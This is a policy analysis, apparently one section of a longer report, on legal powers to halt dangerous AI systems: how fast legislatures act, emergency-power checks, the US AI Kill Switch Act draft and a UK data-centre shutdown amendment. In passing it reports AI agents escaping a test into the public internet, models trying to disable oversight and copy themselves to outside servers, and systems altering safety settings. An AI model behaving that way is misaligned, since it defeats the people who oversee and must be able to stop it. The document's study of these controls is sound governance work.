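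Some of these gaps have narrowed. California and Connecticut now protect frontier developers' safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to do so, though under contract rather than by law. RAND has started running exercises that simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials during an AI crisis, and describes them in a report in its "Day After AGI" series. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

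The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* addresses the lack of shared thresholds with a draft scale of warning signs that runs up to level 5. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so a government that waited until then would act too late.

Responsibility within governments remains unclear. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and legal authority. A June 2026 executive order then divided AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, notes that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Perez finds a similar gap in the California and New York reporting laws, which do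 not specify what the office receiving a report should do with it. In Britain, Jarvis confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the science department's AI risk register includes loss of control. The National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, treats AI as a chronic risk.

### Whether preparation matters more than new powers

A government can supply much of what was missing without an emergency statute, because its existing powers let it choose a lead agency, keep a list of contacts and run exercises. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should fix this coordination first. They rated 13 things a government might need to do, such as mobilizing institutions or containing a deployed model, against a library of crisis scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and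 acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of their decision rules. They want governments to assign a lead institution for each type of crisis and check their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House research which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when the networks should already have been in place.

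The same pilot study also supports the reply that coordination is not enough. When the researchers counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, containing a deployed system qualified in 32 percent of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with excellent contacts but no means of containment could still fail. These numbers are tentative because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and rated each at most twice.

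The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants both preparation and new powers. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, it proposes that the government be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. Some compulsory power is justified, because contacts and exercises cannot force an unwilling company to act. But a general power to direct companies' actions could extend well beyond what is needed to make a developer stop a system or get several firms to cut it off.

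Perez proposes a narrower power, under which an agency could order companies to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order could go to computing providers, companies that host models, and services that connect agents to their tools, and it would have to limit disruption to other customers. It would also depend on a plan made binding before deployment on every party needed to carry out the stop, because an official issuing an emergency order would not have time to find out which companies control the system.

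## Whether legislatures can act fast enough

The third premise in the case for fast authority is that legislatures and courts cannot authorize a stop in time. Whether this is true of legislatures depends on what the emergency requires of them. They can authorize a power before officials use it, years ahead or during the crisis. They can ratify or refuse to ratify a step the executive has already taken. They can also end a power already in use.

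If a crisis has begun and no existing law covers it, a slow legislature delays the response because officials must wait for authorization. Slow *ratification*, meaning approval after the executive has acted, does not delay the response because the order is already in force. A slow vote to end a power does not delay the response either, but it prolongs any abuse.

People who distrust emergency powers disagree about how quickly Congress can act. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, accepts that a deliberative body with two chambers cannot always respond quickly enough, so presidents need some temporary leeway until it has time to act. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023) counters that Congress sits 11 months of the year and its members can return to Washington quickly. It proposes repealing emergency powers wherever Congress could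 respond fast enough itself.

### How long legislatures have taken

The times below are measured from different starting points, because a legislature has nothing to vote on until an event occurs or someone makes a request.

| Case | Type of act | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean martial law, 2024 | End | Declared December 3, 10:23 pm | Voted down about 1 am | 2 hours 37 minutes |
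| Ukrainian martial law, 2022 | Ratify | Decreed February 24 | Approved the same day | Hours |
| British steel powers, 2025 | Authorize | Bill published April 12 | Law the same day | Less than a day |
| US war on Japan, 1941 | Authorize | Attack on December 7 | War declared December 8 | 1 day |
| US force authorization, 2001 | Authorize | Attacks on September 11 | Passed September 14, signed September 18 | 3 days to pass, 7 to become law |
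| French state of emergency, 2015 | Ratify | Declared November 14 | Extended by law November 20 | 6 days |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Authorize | Treasury proposal September 20 | Law October 3 | 13 days |
| US pandemic relief (CARES Act), 2020 | Authorize | Emergency declared March 13 | Law March 27 | 14 days |
| US surveillance and police powers (Patriot Act), 2001 | Authorize | Attacks on September 11 | Law October 26 | 45 days |
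| US border emergency, 2019 | End | Declared February 15 | Veto override failed March 26 | Not ended after 39 days |

### What made the fast votes fast

South Korean lawmakers voted down President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law in 157 minutes, according to *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). They could act this quickly because Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members demands it. They had no bill to draft, no second chamber to persuade and no veto to overcome. All 190 members present, out of 300, voted to lift martial law, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

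The vote could easily have failed. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court verdict that removed Yoon from office, describes soldiers arriving by helicopter and breaking windows to enter the building while police blockaded the grounds. Some members climbed over the wall, and others never got in. Yoon told commanders to break down the doors and drag people out. The court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

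The politics were also favorable. Kwak (2025), a former law professor, considers it crucial that 19 members of Yoon's party joined the opposition. Their support gave the result more weight, but the other 171 votes would have been enough. An assembly controlled by the president's allies would have had the same legal power but might not have used it. Yoon then took another three and a half hours to lift martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* explained that this step had to go through the Cabinet.

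In Britain, Parliament can legislate quickly mainly because the government controls its timetable. The usual gaps in the House of Commons are two weeks between a bill's publication and its first main debate, a week before the committee stage and another week after it, according to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*. A majority of members can vote to skip all of them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists bills that Parliament has rushed through since 1974, most of which the Commons passed in a single day.

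The UK government took a bill through Parliament on Saturday, April 12, 2025, to stop Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, from letting the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold. The Commons met at 11 am and agreed to finish every stage by 2 pm, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates. The Lords agreed to the bill without amendment, and it became law that day, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

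But the day of voting followed a much longer process. Ministers had been negotiating with Jingye since they took office, and an opposition speaker complained that British Steel had announced 16 days earlier, while Parliament was sitting, that it planned to close the site. The government therefore had time to prepare a bill, though members first saw it 90 minutes before they met. It would not have that time if an AI system escaped on a Friday night.

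The US Congress also passed the 2001 authorization of military force quickly, because everyone had seen the attacks, leaders of both parties wanted to act and the operative text was a single sentence. The Patriot Act took six weeks, partly because it amended many existing statutes. In 2008, party leaders supported the bank rescue but many members did not. The House of Representatives rejected it on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, stock prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Before Congress acted, the government relied on older powers. On September 16, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a statute from the 1930s.

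A vote on an AI emergency would probably resemble Congress's votes on the 2008 financial crisis more than its votes after the September 11 attacks in 2001. The evidence would be technical and perhaps classified, and the AI company involved might deny that anything serious had happened.

### Whether haste produced bad law

Congress took only three days after September 11 to pass the force authorization, but it still improved the White House's first draft. That draft would have let the president use force to prevent future terrorism in general. Congress limited the authorization to those responsible for the attacks and those who had harbored them. But it set no end date, and two decades later presidents were still relying on the authorization, including against Islamic State, which had not carried out the attacks.

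Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005, then renewed most of them. Under one of these provisions, the government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of the program in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the provision had never authorized it. Congress could have corrected the law when it debated renewal, but many members did not know how the government was using it.

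The bank rescue benefited from a slower pace. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Over the next nine days, negotiators removed that bar, added an inspector general and an oversight panel, and made the money available in installments. The CARES Act got money to people quickly, partly because it let many applicants certify their own eligibility for unemployment benefits. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. Those losses were large, but slower payments would have hurt many people who had lost their jobs.

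Ministers made Britain's steel law broader than its purpose required because they wanted it passed quickly. A bill about British Steel alone would have been a "hybrid" bill, which goes through a slower procedure, so they wrote one that covers steelmakers in general. Under the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, the Secretary of State may give directions to a steel company if assets it uses in England appear to be at risk of falling out of use. If the company might disobey, the Secretary of State may enter the site by force and do anything with those assets that the company could do. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse can lead to two years in prison.

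The Act has no expiry date. According to Hansard, a minister argued that a fixed end date would weaken the government's bargaining position with Jingye, and promised Parliament regular updates instead. Ghazi, in *Anything but Ironclad*, objects that such promises depend on ministers' good faith, and notes that even the Coronavirus Act of 2020 had an expiry date. The House of Lords considered proposals to add an expiry date to the steel bill but never voted on them.

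The Business Secretary had told the Commons that he did not want the powers for a minute longer than necessary. In February 2026, ministers told the UK Parliament that the directions were still in force and that they had provided about £370 million for raw materials, salaries and other running costs. The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law that July, 15 months after the emergency Act of 2025. Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* reports that the Commons considered repealing the 2025 Act during the June debates.

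The steel powers let the government keep the works supplied, and their long duration does not prove that ministers abused them. But an expiry date takes very little time to write, so urgency is a poor reason to leave it out. The House of Lords Constitution Committee has long recommended expiry dates for rushed laws, so that Parliament can reconsider them more calmly.

### Why Congress struggles to end an emergency

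South Korea's single-chamber legislature can end martial law by a simple majority. In the United States, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end a national emergency against the president's wishes.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in immigration law, which the House had used to overrule the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president for signature or veto. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, 34 senators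 or 146 representatives are now enough to sustain a veto and keep an emergency in force.

President Trump's 2019 border emergency tested the new rule. Trump declared it after Congress refused to provide the money he requested for a border wall. Congress passed two resolutions that year to end it, and Trump vetoed both. Attempts to override the vetoes failed, with votes of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, both short of two-thirds. The Cato Institute concludes that presidents can use emergency powers as they please until a veto-proof majority forms against them.

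The Act does set deadlines to stop congressional leaders from blocking a vote on a resolution. A committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the chamber must vote within three days after that. The other chamber then has the same time, so a resolution can take 36 days to reach the president. A majority can also suspend the deadlines. In March 2025, the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for a resolution to end an emergency that Trump had used to impose tariffs.

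Congress can end an emergency by resolution when the president agrees to sign it. In 2023 it passed a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency, and President Biden signed it despite having opposed it. By then the emergency was three years old, and the administration already planned to end it the following month.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end a military operation if Congress does nothing. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Sixty days later, the president must withdraw them unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline. The president may take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it.

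Presidents have found ways around the 60-day deadline. In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and the Clinton administration argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". Members of Congress sued in both cases, and the courts dismissed the suits without deciding who was right. The deadline has had some influence, since Congress and President Reagan negotiated an 18-month authorization for Marines in Lebanon in 1983. But usually nobody can enforce it when a president ignores it.

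A company could resist an expired order to shut down its AI system more easily than a member of Congress could challenge a war. The company could restart the system and defend itself in court, where it would have a much stronger claim to be heard than the member would.

### Approval or expiry

Several reform bills would have made a national emergency declaration lapse unless Congress approved it. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act would have given Congress 30 days, and the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which the House passed in December 2021, would have given it 20. Under either bill, a president would need majorities in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas a president now needs only a third of one chamber to sustain a veto.

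The Cato Institute objects that these bills would not affect most emergencies. Over 90 percent of modern declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is used mainly for sanctions, and Lee's bill exempts declarations under that law from automatic expiry. Supporters of the exemption want to spare Congress many votes on uncontroversial sanctions. Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center proposed letting new declarations under the law run for 90 days, then holding one annual vote on all continuing programs, from which members could remove individual programs.

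A similar rule already applies to the police in Washington, D.C. The president may take control of them for 30 days, and only Congress can extend that period. As the deadline approached in 2025, Goitein recounts, Trump said that he would declare a national emergency if Congress did not act. None of the 137 powers that such a declaration makes available gives the president authority over those police, and the takeover lapsed in September. An expiry date therefore constrains the executive less if another statute grants the same power.

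South Korea considered a stricter deadline after Yoon's fall. Under a draft constitutional amendment, martial law would have become void if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. Yoon's former party boycotted the vote in May 2026. Only 178 members attended, short of the 191 needed, according to Son (2026), *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*. Under the existing rule, a president gains by keeping members out of the chamber, because a majority must be there to end martial law. The draft would have removed that advantage by making martial law expire without the Assembly's approval.

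An approval deadline gives little protection if legislators approve whatever the executive asks for. France requires parliament to pass a law to extend a state of emergency beyond 12 days. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament passed the first extension within a week by overwhelming majorities, and later passed five more. The emergency lasted until November 2017, when a new statute made versions of several of its powers permanent.

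### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes making emergencies progressively harder to extend. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considers the matter. A simple majority of both chambers could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later two-month extension 80 percent.

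In a House with all 435 members voting, those thresholds come to 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes. A president would need the highest after about six and a half months. By then, just over a fifth of either chamber could end the emergency, so the president would have to keep persuading the opposition that the danger was real. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they had the information to judge. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of these rising thresholds, under which a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and the first requires a majority while later ones require 60 percent.

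Adrian Vermeule, in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), argued that Ackerman's diagnosis undermines his own remedy. If frightened legislators give presidents whatever they ask for, those legislators will also abandon an inconvenient framework in the next panic, since an ordinary majority can repeal a statute at any time. A constitutional rule would avoid that problem but is far harder to adopt. David Cole, another critic, doubted that any legislative majority would protect the unpopular minorities who tend to suffer most in an emergency, and put more trust in judges.

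The 80 percent threshold could also end a power that the country still needs. If copies of a dangerous AI system were still spreading after seven months, 21 senators could block the authority to contain them, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman's scheme is easier to defend if Congress can use those months to write an ordinary law for a lasting threat. That solution carries its own risk, since France's ordinary law preserved much of what the emergency had allowed. A president might also declare a new emergency to return to the lowest threshold, so the rule would have to treat a renewed threat as part of the same emergency.

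### When members cannot meet

Legislators may be unable to assemble in time to meet an approval deadline. The US Constitution requires a majority of each chamber to be present to conduct business. In March 2020, House leaders hoped to pass the CARES Act without bringing everyone back during the pandemic, but Representative Thomas Massie threatened to insist on a quorum, so members had to travel to Washington for the vote.

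From May 2020 until January 2023, the U.S. House let absent members vote by proxy, with a colleague in the chamber casting the vote on their written instructions. Britain's House of Commons briefly let members vote online in May 2020. Remote voting works well when members are ill or scattered, but it needs a sound network, which may have failed in an AI emergency. An attacker might also impersonate members, for example by using a synthetic voice that could fool a clerk who takes votes by telephone.

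Two provisions for keeping the House working after a catastrophe are too slow to help in the first hours. Since 2005, a House rule has allowed fewer members than usual to do business, but only after several days of calling for absent members. Federal law requires special elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats are vacant.

Thirty-five American state constitutions contain versions of a continuity-of-government clause that the federal government circulated during the Cold War. The clauses typically let the legislature fill vacant offices quickly and take other steps to keep the government running. Some also let it depart from ordinary constitutional requirements that have become impractical. Legislatures have rarely invoked the clauses, so courts have hardly examined what events activate them or how far the powers go. Many versions refer to disasters caused by enemy attack. A foreign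 state's AI-run strike on a power grid might qualify, but the accidental escape of a company's AI system probably would not. A faction could also abuse the clauses by claiming that its absent opponents were unable to attend and carrying on without them.

A law with an approval deadline must therefore settle what happens if legislators cannot meet. The War Powers Resolution extends its 60-day limit if an armed attack on the United States makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet. An exception like that could keep a needed measure from lapsing during an emergency, but it also gives an executive a reason to keep members away, as Yoon tried to do. One compromise would let the legislature's presiding officers, rather than the executive, extend the deadline by a few days at a time. South Korea has also tried to protect legislators' ability to meet by barring soldiers and police from entering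 the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, a rule it adopted in July 2025, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025).

### Hours, days and weeks

A legislature can decide a yes-or-no question within hours if existing law has already framed it, such as whether to ratify or end an emergency order, provided its members can meet and a majority is willing. Congress could ratify an order that quickly, but it may never manage to end one because the president can veto the attempt.

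New authority takes longer to get. A government that controls its parliament and has a bill ready can get it in a day. In the United States, a short authorization with broad support takes several days, and a contested or detailed law takes weeks. Even several days is too slow for a theft of model weights, which can be over within a day, or for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted less than three days.

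The third premise is therefore right about powers that a legislature would have to create during the emergency. It does not justify exempting an emergency order from a legislative vote soon after it takes effect, because officials can carry out the order while legislators decide whether it should continue.

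## Emergency powers over AI written in advance

If a legislature cannot create new powers within hours, it must either write them before the emergency or leave officials to rely on older laws. The fourth premise in the case for fast authority is that writing them beforehand works better, partly because anyone can test the text on imagined cases before an official uses it. But the drafters have to guess what the emergency will look like. If they guess too narrowly, officials will improvise anyway, and broad wording meant to avoid that problem may limit officials very little.

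### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American text is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Twelve House members, two of them Republicans, had cosponsored it by October 19. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber.

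Lieu's office published a draft dated July 13, ten days before the bill's introduction. Summaries of the introduced bill give the same size thresholds, deadlines, penalties and exclusion for testing as the draft.

Under the House draft, an AI system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. A startup with a very capable model and few customers would not be covered. As computing gets cheaper, more and more systems would also fall below the $100 million threshold. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching it.

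The Secretary of Homeland Security could close both gaps by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems. The draft requires the Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to do this within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The draft lists factors to consider, such as the burden on small businesses and the risk that a system could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it doesn't limit how broad the definitions can become. The official who holds the emergency power would therefore also help decide which companies it covers.

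The draft would require covered companies to be able to take all four of its stopping actions, from halting a model's output to a full shutdown. The Secretary must consider milder steps when writing the detailed rules, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or switching its users to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The draft does not repeat that instruction for emergency orders, which need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An order "may include" any of the four actions. A Secretary could argue that this wording allows other actions too, which would weaken the limit the list seems to set.

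The Secretary alone decides whether an incident has occurred. The Secretary must consult two officials, but neither can block an order, and the president can dismiss all three. A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and operating records, notify its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

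A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that files at the last moment could therefore wait until a week after the order for an answer. It may also petition the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the draft does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer.

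Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The higher penalty would be roughly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15 percent of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The Secretary can impose either penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The draft speeds up the order, but a rich company determined to keep its system running might risk the penalty, and the Attorney General would then have to ask a federal district court to make it comply.

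### Hard cases for the draft

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to two events, OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face and the advanced hacking abilities of two Anthropic models. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but the Secretary probably could not have used it in either case.

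A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. OpenAI described the break-in as part of an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). One of the models was also unreleased, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI could have cited both facts to contest an order. The government could have replied that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left when they reached the public internet. Both readings are plausible, and officials would have had to choose between them during the attack.

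The draft needs some exclusion of this kind, because testers try to provoke sabotage and concealment, and a successful test could otherwise count as an emergency. But it could exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment, so that an escape could still count as one. The drafters probably did not have the break-in in mind, because they dated their text eight days before OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after that announcement with the exclusion still in it.

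The words "has occurred" cause a different problem, because the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident has already happened. One of the bill's endorsers, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies must be able to do. Suppose a developer learns that its public model gives reliable instructions for making a biological weapon. If the model otherwise behaves as its developer intended, and has not resisted or deceived anyone, the Secretary might be unable to issue an emergency order until someone carries out an attack. In the June case, too, the government said it was concerned about a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that nobody had shown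 any harm.

Other triggers require very little, since one unauthorized change to a safety restriction is enough even if it hurts nobody. The draft therefore allows a faster response to a system that misbehaves than to people who misuse an obedient one. An early trigger can be valuable when an AI has begun to disable its controls, but an official looking for a pretext could also use it by waiting for a real but trivial incident instead of inventing one.

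A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's general deadline is the same, and both are too long to help during an attack. The Secretary could subpoena documents sooner, but only after learning of a possible incident from someone else.

The power to suspend users is the easiest part of the draft to abuse. Once the Secretary has found a covered incident, an order may require a company to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. The suspension must be proportionate to the incident, but the account need not have been involved in it. In the imagined election case, a chatbot might alter one of its safety settings, and the Secretary might then order its developer to suspend several accounts used by opposition campaign staff. Under the draft, the developer could appeal but the campaign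 would be guaranteed only a notice, and only if practicable. Limiting suspensions to accounts involved in the incident would remove most of this danger without slowing a legitimate order.

An order also has no expiry date, and the draft does not specify what a company must do before it may restart its system. These gaps make the 60-day deadline for going to court more important. A company that expects the suspension to end soon might comply for two months and miss its chance to challenge an order that is still in force.

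The Secretary must report to Congress "upon" an order, explaining the determination behind it and listing each action the company had to take. "Upon" suggests a prompt report, but the draft sets no specific deadline. The draft also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable because the records might reveal weaknesses attackers could exploit, but the exemption leaves legislators and the public more dependent on a report that could arrive late.

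### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors and their allies point out that no federal law requires the developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to settle the matter before a crisis occurs. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that, just as brakes allow cars to go fast, being able to stop their agents will allow developers to sell them for riskier work.

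These are strong arguments for requiring companies to maintain an off switch. Industry has long used such switches. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have standardized systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The arguments are weaker for letting a cabinet secretary decide when to use the switch. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but a voter could want every company to have that capability and still not trust the government to control it.

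Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

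Kennedy's version would give a president no new power to abuse. It would also do nothing about a company that can stop its system but refuses to. The House bill covers that situation, and its thresholds for cost and revenue partly address Paul's worry about ordinary software.

Klaassen and Frazier consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House draft gives the power to the Secretary, but the other two concerns are harder to dismiss. The draft says an order "may include" the listed actions, which perhaps allows others, and its loss-of-control trigger covers events ranging from a changed setting to a catastrophe.

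Some critics oppose the whole approach. In an article published by the University of Florida (2026), Bambauer and Nguyen argue that a kill switch will not solve the problem that worries its supporters. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. Better practice in these areas might well have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI had a warning in June. But prevention sometimes fails, and officials would then have to improvise if the law covered only prevention.

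CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, had a built-in way for investigators to read the messages it protected. Security experts objected that others might exploit it. A shutdown mechanism carries a similar risk, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable every hospital or bank that relied on the model. The comparison is imperfect because the draft leaves the company in control of the switch and gives the government no remote access to it. A company that hosts a model can also usually cut off its customers already. The danger would grow if the Secretary's rules required every company to build the same mechanism.

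Another objection is that the bill relies on the company to carry out a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Cutting grid power may not be enough, since data centers in two recent events kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. The duty to maintain an off switch partly answers this criticism, but it does not help when the company has lost control of the system, because the Secretary's orders go to that same company.

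### Britain's last-resort powers

A British proposal focuses instead on data centers. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center or an AI system it runs. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the amendment, and 11 other members, including two Conservatives, had signed it by early June 2026.

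To use these powers, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system running in a data center had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A minister could therefore act before anyone died, which the American draft allows only if one of its other triggers applies. A chatbot changing one safety setting would not meet the test. The powers would still not cover the dangerous but obedient model, because they require a compromised network.

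Sobel's text is also stronger on preparation. Data centers would need shutdown equipment, regular exercises, and a secure channel for receiving the order, which would make it harder for an impostor to send a false one. Before reopening, a data center would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another, so the operator would know in advance what it had to do to resume work.

The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would learn the reasons for the direction much sooner than the American draft guarantees for Congress. But a debate need not end in a vote, and the amendment sets no expiry date for a direction.

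The amendment's weakest point is enforcement. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that a data center had broken the regulations or might be about to, the regulations could allow officials to close the premises, turn off systems or take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. That last phrase could let officials direct a system as well as stop it. As a check, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The amendment does not expressly give the same right to an operator that obeys the original direction.

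Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version of this in the House of Lords. The government refused calls for a kill switch in September 2026, then proposed some powers of its own in October. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported the refusal, and its title quotes the objection that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Britain could not rely on its own switch for protection against a model running in an American data center, but the objection is a poor reason to go without one for systems running in Britain, where an order could take effect.

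### Stopping powers in other countries

Several governments already have some authority to stop an AI system or service. The survey by Perez includes the following provisions.

| Provision | Who may order a stop | When | What the order affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate | The availability of a general-purpose model on the market |
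| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The running system |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The responsible state agencies | When necessary after a serious incident | The system, through suspension, recall or reassessment |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI, Article 21 | The relevant regulators | When a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | The service |

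Under the European power, a provider that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But regulators designed the power to control what companies sell, and the AI Act's two-to-15-day deadlines for reporting serious incidents suit an investigation better than an attack in progress.

Korea's wording comes closest to an emergency power in the ordinary sense, because an agency can act before harm occurs. Anyone who receives a demand must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it was never required to build. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

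Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national division of responsibilities in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension themselves. During a transition period, officials can also act on a risk of serious harm from systems that were already running when the law took effect. China's provisions mainly serve to control information. Under its 2023 measures, regulators normally issue warnings and an order to correct the problem before they suspend a service, so they can't act quickly unless they treat the case as serious. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots also require providers themselves to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the records.

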